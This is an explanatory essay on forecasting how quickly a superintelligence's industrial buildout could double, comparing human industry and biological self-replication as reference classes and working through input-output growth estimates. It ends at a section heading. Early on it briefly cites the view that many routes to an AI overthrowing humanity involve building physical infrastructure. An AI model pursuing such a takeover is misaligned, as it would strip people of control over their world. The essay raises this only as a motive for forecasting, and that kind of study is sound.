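# Choosing a reference class for superintelligent buildout: human industry or biological self-replication

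## What is being forecast, and why does the reference class matter?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human experts at almost all cognitive work. If one existed, it would start out as software running on hardware that people build and power. To do much in the physical world, it would need more chips and electricity, which would require a buildout, meaning a physical expansion of factories, machines, robots, mines and power supply. Estimates of how long a superintelligent buildout would take to double in size range from hours to decades.

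Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses "industrial explosion" for the rapid, possibly accelerating growth that follows once robots and factories can make more robots and factories without human labour. The speed of this growth matters because, as Forethought points out in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), many routes by which an AI could overthrow humanity involve building new physical infrastructure. A country that led in AI and robotics might also turn fast growth into a decisive military lead.

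The economy being forecast mostly makes equipment for making more equipment. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes its output as machinery, materials, energy and factories, and its workforce as robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases. Its growth rate does not depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, measures growth in physical output and does not convert it into gross domestic product, because goods that machines make in enormous quantities would become very cheap and the prices needed for the conversion would lose their meaning.

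### Start date, initial speed and speed ceiling

People arguing about how fast a buildout would go often conflate three quantities. The start date is when machines can do enough of the work to expand without waiting for human workers. The initial speed is the growth rate from that date, using roughly the technology available then. The speed ceiling is the growth rate after every improvement that physics and engineering allow.

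New technologies take years to spread, but Binder argues that this lag would at worst delay an industrial explosion. This claim concerns the start date and doesn't address the later growth rate. A faster growth rate can outweigh a later start. A buildout that begins in 2030 and doubles every year has grown 32-fold by 2035, but one of the same initial size that begins in 2035 and doubles every month overtakes it in under six months.

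Even the initial speed depends on what one counts. In Binder's model of the US economy, the new automated sector grows quickly from almost nothing, while total output takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in another two. Forethought counts robots and other machines that do physical work, and tentatively estimates that their first doublings after full automation would each take about a year. It expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles, and roughly guesses that at maximum speed a doubling would take days or weeks.

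### Doubling time and payback time

Exponential growth is growth in proportion to what already exists. If a stock K grows at a continuous rate r, then after a time t it stands at

K(t) = K₀e^(rt),

where K₀ is the stock at the start and e is about 2.718. The stock has doubled when e^(rt) reaches 2. That takes a time of 0.693/r, since 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A continuous rate of 0.59 per year, one of the estimates in Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), corresponds to a doubling time of 1.2 years and an increase of about 80% over twelve months.

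Ten doublings multiply a stock by 1,024, so the time to grow a thousandfold is about ten doubling times.

| Doubling time | Continuous growth rate, per year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 0.028 | 250 years |
| 6 years | 0.12 | 60 years |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 10 years |
| 6 weeks | 6.0 | 14 months |
| 1 day | 250 | 10 days |
| 1 hour | 6,100 | 10 hours |

The yearly rates in the bottom rows only put everything in one unit. Nothing that doubles hourly keeps it up for a year.

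Growth rates for machines usually start from a payback time, the time a piece of capital needs to produce as much as it took to make it. Suppose the machines in a stock K have a payback time P, so that they turn out new machines at a rate of K/P. If all of that output goes straight back into the stock and nothing wears out, then

dK/dt = K/P, and therefore K(t) = K₀e^(t/P).

If machines pay for themselves in time P, their growth rate is 1/P and their doubling time is 0.693P. With a payback time of one year, they double in a little over eight months rather than twelve, because the machines they finish in January help build more in February.

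Freitas and Zachary (1981) made the same point with whole factories, in their proposal for a 100-ton lunar plant that could make 100 tons of its own components a year. If each plant builds its own copy alone, the number of plants doubles every year. With the first year spent on setup, there are 512 plants after ten years. If all the plants work together on each new copy, N plants finish the next one in 1/N of a year, so the time to reach N plants is roughly 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N years. For large N, that sum grows like the natural logarithm of N, as continuous reinvestment implies. The number of plants then reaches about 12,000 in ten years.

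Actual growth is slower than 1/P. If only a share s of output is reinvested in the stock, and the stock wears out at a rate d, the growth rate drops to s/P − d. With a one-year payback, half of output reinvested and wear of 10% a year, the doubling time rises from 0.69 years to 1.7 years. Even with full reinvestment and no wear, a six-month delay between committing resources to a machine and switching it on raises the doubling time for the same one-year payback from eight months to about twelve.

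The payback time P also has to cover the whole system. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a mass-produced humanoid robot would cost $30,000 and do about $260,000 worth of work a year, which gives a payback time of six weeks. On that basis alone, the number of robots would double every month. The economy that makes them would take about a year to double, because more robots are of little use without more steel, machine tools and buildings. The paper's fourth part therefore defines a sector's payback time to include every input it uses indirectly through its suppliers. Each sector's payback time then limits how fast the whole economy can grow.

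Published estimates do not always distinguish payback time from doubling time. In one calculation, Forethought divides the capital in US manufacturing by the sector's annual value added, gets about two, and interprets this as a doubling time of two years. Under the assumptions above, two years is the payback time, and the doubling time would be about 17 months. This error is small compared with the other uncertainties in that estimate.

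### Self-replicating systems and closure

A self-replicating system is an organism or a set of machines that makes a working copy of itself. Its individual parts don't have to copy themselves. No enzyme in a bacterium does, and Forethought thinks robots would probably replicate collectively too, with machines across many factories making parts for one another. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, applies the term to any manufacturing economy that produces all of its own structure, whether people or computers control it. By that definition, human industry already replicates itself.

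Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and control that a system can supply without outside help. Freitas and Zachary ask whether the system can make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. They cite studies of manufacturing in space that put attainable closure at 90–96%. The remainder would come from Earth as "vitamin parts" such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. A gap of that size can determine the growth rate. If an outside supplier provides 5% of every copy and cannot expand, the system can never produce more than twenty times what the supplier delivers, however fast its own machines run.

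Replication times mean little unless we know which parts and materials the system is supplied with. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, gives the extreme case of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that lacks only the fuse. Such robots could double in number in seconds, but that doubling time would be useless for predicting how long a factory needs to build another factory from ore.

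### The outside view and the reference class problem

Nobody has observed a superintelligence building factories, so a forecaster has to take a growth rate from something else or calculate one. The standard account of how to choose comparable cases and use them well is Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They distinguished singular information, which concerns the particular case, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. People rely heavily on singular information even when they have little of it. Kahneman and Tversky recommended starting from the average of a reference class, a set of comparable cases with known outcomes, and adjusting it only as far as the forecaster's record of prediction justifies.

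Suppose a publisher wants to forecast the sales of a new novel. The editor guesses 12,000 copies, while books in that category sell 4,000 on average. The editor would correctly pick which of two manuscripts will sell better about 80% of the time, which Kahneman and Tversky convert into a rough correlation of 0.6 between guesses and sales. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. If the editor's guesses bore no relation to sales, the forecast should be the category average of 4,000.

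Forecasting from a reference class later became known as the outside view, and forecasting from the details of the case as the inside view. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association has encouraged planners since 2005 to add reference class forecasting to their traditional methods, particularly for non-routine projects. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman wrote that the outside view indicates roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen".

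That condition is hard to meet because the novel belongs to many classes at once, including its author's books, books on its topic, and hardcover novels on sale that year. Suppose the author's earlier books averaged 9,000 copies. With the same editor, guess and formula, the forecast is then 10,800. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a broad class has a well-known distribution but may be too mixed for a meaningful comparison, while a narrow class is the natural comparison but the new book may fall outside the range of the books in it. Statisticians and philosophers call the general difficulty the reference class problem: a case belongs to many classes with different rates, and the data alone do not determine which class is right. People often see it as a weakness of theories that define probability as frequency, but Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that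 rival theories face versions of it as well.

Choosing a reference class is harder for a buildout than for a novel. A publisher can look up the sales of other novels, but Kahneman and Tversky noted that long-term forecasting never has directly relevant distributional data. They thought some questions, such as when leukaemia will be cured, were essentially unique, leaving an expert with only singular information. The choice also matters more for a buildout, because switching classes can change the forecast doubling time by a factor of thousands, whereas it changed the novel's forecast by about a quarter.

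### From decades to hours

An anchor is the growth rate a forecaster takes from a reference class as a starting point. One obvious source is the record of human industry. Binder puts the present doubling time of physical output at a few decades. Some products have grown faster. According to Forethought, the number of robots in the world last doubled in six years, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars took about two years to double while demand for them was high.

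The rival anchor is biological self-replication. According to Forethought, in good conditions rats can double in about six weeks, fruit flies in days and some bacteria in hours. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) puts the fastest bacterial doubling at about 500 seconds. It also reports doubling times almost eight orders of magnitude longer, or roughly a thousand years, for bacteria in extreme environments, so speeds within biology vary more than the gap between rats and factories. People who favour this anchor tend to use the fast end as an existence proof, meaning a real case that shows something is possible but not how likely or how soon it is elsewhere. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, goes further and claims that organisms are nowhere near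 the theoretical limits, which would mean that replication could be faster than in any living thing.

Today's industry with human labour removed falls between the two. Economies can manufacture machines but not workers, and Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude from a review of economic models that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then replicate themselves. Binder estimates the doubling time using input-output tables, which are government records of what each industry buys from every other, and gets about a year with present production methods. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets those methods adapt to robot labour and gets four to eight months. No such economy has ever existed, so these figures are calculated from how its parts would fit together, which makes them closer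 to an inside view than to a record of past cases.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, mentions a faster design by Binder, a minimal solar power system that abundant robot labour could double in weeks. Epoch AI accepts the fruit fly as proof that physical things can double in days, but calls the comparison weak evidence about what AI will do and "prone to reference class tennis", in which each side keeps citing the class that suits it. Settling the dispute requires a test of which class fits, and any such test depends on why industry and organisms grow at the speeds they do.

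## How fast has human industry grown, and what limited it?

The growth rate of human industry depends heavily on how much of the economy one measures. World output takes 15 years or more to double, while some industries have doubled their output in six months. A small part of an economy can grow quickly by drawing workers, materials and machines from the rest, which the economy as a whole cannot do.

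### Whole economies

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that world output has doubled about every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, and no single technology changed it much. Growth has since slowed to about 3% a year, roughly the World Bank's average for this century, and at that rate output takes about 23 years to double.

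Countries catching up with richer ones have grown much faster. According to official figures, China's economy grew about 10% a year from 1980 to 2010, doubling roughly every seven years. China was adopting existing technology from elsewhere, moving farm workers into factories and, at the height of the boom, investing more than 40% of its output.

A rough calculation shows how much the investment share matters. Suppose an economy's capital is worth three years of output and wears out at 4.5% a year. If the economy invests a fifth of its output, its capital grows by about 2% a year, and if it invests 42%, its capital grows by 9.5%. If it invested everything, its capital would double in about two and a half years, provided someone could operate the new machines.

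The United States came closest to that kind of effort in the Second World War. Its real output nearly doubled between 1939 and 1944, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, but 17% of its workforce had been unemployed at the start. The country could not repeat that growth once those people had jobs.

### Single industries

The wartime figures below come from US government statistics. The Chinese figures come from the National Energy Administration and the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers, whose electric vehicle figures include plug-in hybrids.

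| Industry | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft, yearly output | 5,900 (1939) | 96,000 (1944) | 15 months |
| US merchant ships, yearly deadweight tons | 1.2 million (1941) | 19 million (1943) | 6 months |
| Solar power in China, total capacity | 390 GW (2022) | 890 GW (2024) | 20 months |
| Electric vehicles in China, yearly sales | 1.4 million (2020) | 6.9 million (2022) | 10 months |
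| Electric vehicles in China, yearly sales | 6.9 million (2022) | 12.9 million (2024) | 27 months |

None of these industries supplied its own inputs. US aircraft makers grew from tens of thousands of workers to about two million, most of whom came from other jobs or outside the workforce. Shipyards cut the time to build a Liberty ship, the standard wartime freighter, from about eight months to about six weeks, but they could not make their own steel. In July 1942 the government cancelled a contract for 200 Liberty ships at a new yard in New Orleans because there was too little steel.

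Such booms have usually ended because demand weakened. Aircraft output peaked in the spring of 1944, when the armed forces began to need fewer planes. Chinese developers connected about 93 GW of solar power in May 2025, just before less generous pricing rules took effect, and about 14 GW in June, although the factories could have kept making panels. Electric vehicle sales in China slowed as their share of the market approached half.

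The number of industrial robots has grown much more slowly. Factories had 5 million in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The number had more than doubled in seven years, so the latest doubling took a little under seven years, slightly longer than Forethought's figure of six. At 9% a year, the next doubling would take eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, but the stock rose by only about 400,000, which implies that nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, growing about 7% a year from 2026.

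The number of humanoid robots is growing far faster, from a tiny base. Estimates of shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 40,000. The lowest is from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, reported in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), which also gives a count of 22,000 from another firm, Counterpoint Research. The highest is from a Chinese industry committee and covers China alone, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Counterpoint estimates that shipments grew about fourfold in a year. The market research company IDC estimates that they grew more than fivefold, to nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). Both rates imply a doubling every five or six months. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026)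 reported that Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September.

Few of these robots do industrial work. In the first half of 2026, entertainment, research, education and data collection took more than 60% of shipments, manufacturing 13% and logistics 5%, according to Counterpoint's breakdown in Yang (2026), *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Based on Counterpoint's total, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses. Factories probably installed some 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same six months.

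The robotics federation counts only about 7,000 sales of full-size humanoids in 2025. It says that many still need a remote human operator and that industrial buyers lack a strong business case (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). AgiBot, the largest producer, had built 20,000 humanoids by September, but it told Global Times that making a working prototype, designing a version fit for mass production, and setting up supply chains and quality control are all separate challenges (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). The current doubling time therefore mostly measures how quickly a new product is finding its first buyers, and is poor evidence of how fast robots could build robots.

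### Single factories

Tesla finished the first phase of its Shanghai car plant in 2019, by its own count 168 working days after getting the permits. It delivered the first cars within a year of breaking ground. Near Berlin, Tesla took about two years from clearing the land to delivering cars in March 2022, and it did not get its final environmental permit until that month.

Chip factories can take years to build. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, began building in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. It blamed delays partly on a shortage of workers who could install its specialised equipment. Data centres can be faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got 100,000 AI chips running in Memphis in 122 days. It used an existing factory building, bought the chips from Nvidia and brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not yet supply enough power.

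These construction times are useful as estimates of the delay between committing resources to a plant and getting output from it. With human builders and a cooperative government, that delay can be well under a year, even for a large and complicated factory. None of these times should be treated as a doubling time. The Shanghai plant, for example, makes cars, and other companies made its presses, robots and steel, so its closure as a self-replicating system is close to zero.

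### Which limits would automation remove?

The shortage of workers is the clearest example of a limit on industrial growth. Hanson notes that wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and calls human time and attention the economy's one permanent shortage. During World War II, Ford struggled to staff its huge new bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, which in one month hired 2,900 people and lost 3,100. Machines that could do all the work would end this shortage if factories could make enough of them.

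Reinvestment is low mostly because of the same labor shortage. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder argues that building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody would be available to staff them. With robot workers, reinvesting much more would be profitable. Owners might still choose to consume a large share of output, and Binder estimates that reinvesting only half would lengthen the doubling time from about a year to 20 months.

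Demand would also matter less, because a buildout would be the main user of its own output. This only works if the machines are useful, which most humanoid robots are not yet.

Learning would slow a superintelligent buildout less than it slowed human industry. A skill that one robot acquires can be copied to all the others, so nothing like the training of two million aircraft workers would be necessary. A superintelligence could also design better plants and foresee more of their faults, though some faults will presumably still show up only when the plant runs.

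Permits and supply chains would still limit growth. An AI that obeyed the law would have to wait for approvals, as Tesla did in Germany, although it could build where approvals come quickly. Automated shipyards in 1942 would still have run out of steel, and building more steel mills would have taken time. Binder is less worried about raw materials, since mining is only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels at today's costs would push the doubling time towards two years.

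The fastest industrial booms are a better guide to an automated buildout than world output is, because they had nearly unlimited labour and money. But they probably overstate how fast a whole industrial system could grow, since each could draw on an economy many times its size, which a buildout could do only while it was small.

### Three growth modes

These cases all come from the industrial era. Over longer periods, the growth rate has changed enormously. Hanson divides human history into three growth modes, each a long period of roughly steady exponential growth. For foragers, he measures size by population, which rose from about 10,000 to 4 million over two million years.

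| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold | 10 so far |

Each growth mode took over in less time than the economy had needed to double under the previous one. Hanson writes that if another mode arrived with a similar speed-up, the world economy would double every week to every month. His own ratios give a slower range, since dividing a 15-year doubling time by 250 gives about three weeks and dividing it by 60 gives three months. In his scenario, growth would reach one doubling a year within three years of a noticeable break from the trend, and the economy might then grow a millionfold in another two years.

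A forecaster can therefore use the same history to support opposite conclusions. Growth barely changed over the last century, through electrification, the rise of the chemical industry and computing, which suggests that it will continue. But the last two million years can be read as a series of long periods of steady growth that ended abruptly. Industry has already gone through about as many doublings as its predecessors, so on this reading another break may be near. A third possibility is that growth sped up smoothly as the world economy got larger, at least until the twentieth century, a hypothesis the economist Michael Kremer made famous in 1993. Ben Garfinkel examines it in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and is sceptical, largely because figures for output in the distant past are so unreliable.

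Three modes give only two transitions, which is very little to extrapolate from. Suppose the two speed-ups, 250-fold and 60-fold, are random draws from a single lognormal distribution. The standard formula for predicting a third draw then gives a 50% chance that the next doubling time would be between about two weeks and five months. The 90% interval runs from about half an hour to 300 years. Even this assumes that there will be another transition and that it will be the same kind of event as the first two.

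Hanson's estimates of the doubling time have ranged from days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) gave between one month and four years. A May 2000 revision of his longer paper gave a doubling time of weeks, while the abstract of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) says that the data "weakly suggests" one of days. In a passage quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, he made the forecast conditional on taking the sequence of modes seriously and assuming that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones.

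Hanson's later argument in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* relies less on the pattern than on a mechanism. He suggests that a new growth mode begins when something unblocks a powerful feedback loop. People can imagine thousands of such loops, but he counts only about five of these jumps in the history of life and the universe, so he expects almost any proposed loop to disappoint. He makes an exception for factories that can produce substitutes for workers, because standard growth theory implies that output would then grow in proportion to capital.

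This is a much better reason to expect a jump than the dates of two earlier jumps. Hanson's estimate of its speed is less convincing. He says that factories can usually double their capital in a few weeks to a few months, but he offers no calculation, and Forethought's figures for US manufacturing imply a payback time of about two years.

### The case for the slow anchor

Many economists expect AI to have modest effects on growth. The best-known estimate is from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu starts from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy, and that automating about 23% of that work, or 4.6% of the total, would be profitable within ten years. He uses an average labour saving of 27%, which reduces the total cost of those tasks by about 14% because labour is only part of the cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives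 a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade. Allowing for extra investment, he estimates that GDP would rise by roughly 1% to 1.5%.

Binder objects that an estimate of this kind essentially freezes AI at its 2023 capabilities for ten years. Even with better AI, the method would be a poor fit for a buildout. The formula adds up cost savings, so even if machines could do every task and labour cost nothing, it would give a one-off productivity gain of a little over 50%. It does not model machines making more machines, year after year. Acemoglu was answering a different question, and his figure is very weak evidence of how fast an automated industry could expand.

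In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development and adoption of useful products. They expect adoption to take decades because people, organisations and laws change slowly. Their main precedent is the electric motor. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and production lines around electricity and retrained their workers.

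This is good evidence about how existing companies adopt new technology, but it is less relevant to new factories designed around robots. Binder expects AI workers to spread more like an influx of skilled labourers than like cars or railways. He claims that slow diffusion can only delay an industrial explosion. That seems right for delays caused by habit and retraining, but less clearly right for permits, liability rules and safety testing, which could slow every new plant for as long as they remained in force. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will become superintelligent in the sense that matters here, so their timeline is not a forecast of what would happen if it did.

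Matt Clancy raises the objection that addresses the mechanism most directly, in a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu published as *The Great Inflection*. He points out that people have been automating work for more than a century, yet US growth has stayed at about 2% a year. He explains this with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In this model, inventing new technology requires many different tasks, and none can be skipped. Suppose that machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, which frees people to work on the rest, while every remaining task becomes 1% harder. The two effects cancel, so growth stays constant however much work machines have already taken over. Growth accelerates only if automation speeds up a great deal or becomes complete.

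Besiroglu replies that growth was slow because earlier machines never fully replaced workers, an essential input that could not be manufactured, and biology limits population growth to a few per cent a year. AI that could do everything people do would remove that limit, since companies can make more chips far faster than a population can grow. He put the chance of explosive growth after such automation at 65%, where explosive growth means at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Clancy put the chance at 10% to 20%.

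Both accounts predict steady growth while automation is gradual and incomplete, so the past century cannot show that growth would stay slow after full automation. Anyone who uses it to argue this has to name some other limit that would keep growth near its present rate. The record is much more informative about partial automation. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, freed workers could move into those jobs and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years.

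## How fast could today's industry copy itself without human labour?

If machines did all the work, a buildout could grow only as fast as mines, power stations and factories could together produce another set of themselves. Government statistics contain most of the numbers needed to estimate that speed. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed input-output tables in the 1930s, used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, his projection was within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

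### The Von Neumann growth rate

The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady growth an economy can sustain with given production methods if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it. The calculation uses the inputs each industry uses up, the capital (equipment and buildings) it holds per unit of yearly output, and how fast that capital wears out. The output left after replacing inputs and worn-out capital goes into new capital. How much is left depends on the mix of industries, and one mix grows faster than all the others.

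An example with two industries and invented numbers shows why. In this economy one kind of machine does everything. In the machine works, each machine can make one new machine a year, using up 10 tonnes of steel. In the steelworks, each machine makes 30 tonnes of steel a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year, and ore and labour are free. With 100 machines to divide between the two, the results are:

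| In the machine works | In the steelworks | New machines per year | Growth rate, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| 75 | 25 | 75 | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
| 90 | 10 | 30 | 0.20 | 3.5 years |

With the 100 machines split evenly, the steelworks makes 1,500 tonnes of steel a year, but the machine works can use only 500. With 90 machines in the machine works, there is enough steel for only 30 new machines a year. Growth is fastest with 75 machines in the machine works and 25 in the steelworks, when the supply of steel exactly matches demand. The Von Neumann growth rate is therefore 0.65 a year. If steel could be made without machines, all 100 could make machines, and their number would double in nine months instead of 13.

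The growth rate falls from 0.65 to 0.58 if every machine needs a robot operator that takes a tenth as much work and steel to build as the machine and wears out at the same rate.

With hundreds of industries the principle is the same. Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. The table A records the inputs each industry uses up per unit of output, B the capital it holds, and D the capital it must replace each year. If nothing goes to consumers, then

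x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt).

When every industry grows at the same rate g, this becomes

(I − A − D)x = gBx,

where I is the identity matrix. A standard theorem about such tables guarantees that one mix x with positive output in every industry solves the equation, and its g is the Von Neumann growth rate. Measuring output in dollars instead of tonnes does not change g.

### An estimate for the United States

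The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how fast 398 US industries could copy themselves without human labour, using data from 2017. Binder counts about $27 trillion of private equipment and buildings, and adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities because private industry depends on them. If labour cost nothing and plants kept their present hours, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years.

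Many plants stand idle for much of the week. Binder uses a Census Bureau survey to estimate how much more they could make with the same equipment. At the survey's "emergency utilisation" level, plants run day and night, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. That raises the growth rate to 0.85. If every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, the rate would be 1.38. Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the two. He assumes that machines wear out with age, however heavily they are used. If they wore out in proportion to their output instead, the two rates would be lower by about 0.025 and 0.09.

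Labour would not be free, because the robots and computers have to be built. A $30,000 robot running around the clock would work about as many hours as four full-time employees. Binder also assumes that one eight-chip server, which costs about $425,000 including its share of a data centre, could do the thinking of about 130 workers. The 130 figure comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans four orders of magnitude.

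With these costs, growth at emergency utilisation falls only from 0.85 to 0.79. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, it falls to 0.46. In Binder's own model, that tenfold increase lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18, though he writes in his article for AI Frontiers that it would not affect the growth rate significantly. Growth can be fast even if robots cost more than he expects, but their cost matters more than the article suggests.

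Rapid growth would also use up the best mineral deposits. Mined copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. When the grade halves, miners must process twice as much rock per tonne of copper. Binder estimates that an economy five times today's size would need twice as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. If the economy were ten times today's size, miners would be digging ore with about 0.15% copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary silicate rock, and extracting them would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Even so, Binder finds that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings, and aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses.

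Energy is a bigger problem. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital with present methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, out of about 1,500 billion that remain recoverable. To account for the rising cost of both minerals and energy, he assumes that mining and drilling require twice as much capital, which brings the growth rate to 0.70.

This adjustment looks too small for an economy that has given up fossil fuels. In a separate calculation, Binder replaces the whole grid with nuclear power at projected 2030 costs and gets a rate of 0.50. Solar panels with four hours of battery storage give 0.45, though that much storage would not keep factories running through the night. Neither rate allows for construction time. The headline figures therefore fit the first few doublings best, while gas and coal are still available.

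Binder then allows for the time between committing resources and getting output. Materials go into a building gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time. He uses a delay of six months for buildings, assuming a year of construction, and one month for equipment. Finally, he lets people consume part of the output, using a standard economic model of saving with settings that amount to reinvesting a little over half.

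| Included in the estimate | Emergency utilisation | All 168 hours of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction delays | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Consumption | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

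*Growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets. Each row adds to the one above it.*

No single assumption about construction changes the conclusion. If buildings had an average delay of two years and equipment six months, growth before the allowance for costlier resources would still be 0.46 a year. Consumption matters more, but it is a choice, and Binder argues that competition would push saving up. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years.

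Binder calls the estimate conservative because it includes no new technology beyond the automation itself. But it is optimistic in assuming the fastest mix, in which every industry is exactly the right size for the others and nobody builds the wrong factory. A superintelligence would presumably plan better than today's companies, but it would still have to deal with breakdowns and faulty parts.

### Other countries and older methods

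Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. He sets aside Ireland, where multinationals book profits from production elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, where the capital data look wrong. The remaining 16 range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The US figure is also 0.54, somewhat lower than with the detailed tables, because broad categories average fast industries with slow ones. So the result does not depend on a peculiarity of US statistics. The comparison leaves out China and developing countries. Binder thinks developing countries might grow faster because they use more labour and less machinery, but he could not find detailed enough tables to check.

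The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets production methods change, but only to methods that exist or once existed. Binder gives each industry its own delay, and assumes that AI would eliminate the time spent on permits and build as fast as the fastest projects on record. Growth is then 0.68 a year, before allowing for depleted resources. Removing the things that industry needs only because it employs people, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs, raises growth to 0.88 a year. Binder is most confident about this change.

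Binder is less sure of three other changes. Better management could bring average plants closer to the best ones. Factories could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year. And since robot labour would cost about 8% of present wages, many plants could use more labour and less machinery. With all four changes the growth rate is 1.28, or 1.41 if engineers could make each kind of capital as cheap as Binder thinks possible. His limits on how cheap capital could become are estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on measurements.

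Old factories provide better evidence. In the US tables, which go back to 1947, the free-labour growth rate has more than halved over time. Companies replaced workers with machinery over those decades, which raised output per worker but also tied up more capital for each tonne of steel. To illustrate, Binder compares a 1947 mill that employs fifty workers with a 2017 mill that employs five and needs far more machinery. The newer mill is cheaper to run today, but if robots made labour almost free, industry could grow faster by building mills like the older one.

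Binder found 97 industries whose products he could compare across the decades, and had a computer choose each industry's cheapest method from five different years. When he used only goods comparable in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and removed the facilities for human workers, growth reached 1.12 a year. With all 97 industries, better management and cheaper capital, it reached 1.69 to 1.84.

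Binder's central range is one to two a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. If people consumed a little under half of output, the doubling time would be roughly eight to 15 months. He has not recalculated the effect of depletion for these older methods, some of which may use more fuel or ore.

Construction delays become harder to overcome as growth speeds up. Suppose capital would grow at a rate a if new machines started work immediately. With a delay of L, it grows at a slower rate g, where

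g = a·e^(−gL).

With a six-month construction delay, doubling machine productivity, a, from 1 to 2 per year raises the growth rate, g, only from 0.70 to 1.13 per year. To double in weeks, as rats do, industry would therefore need much faster construction as well as more productive machines.

### Two rougher estimates

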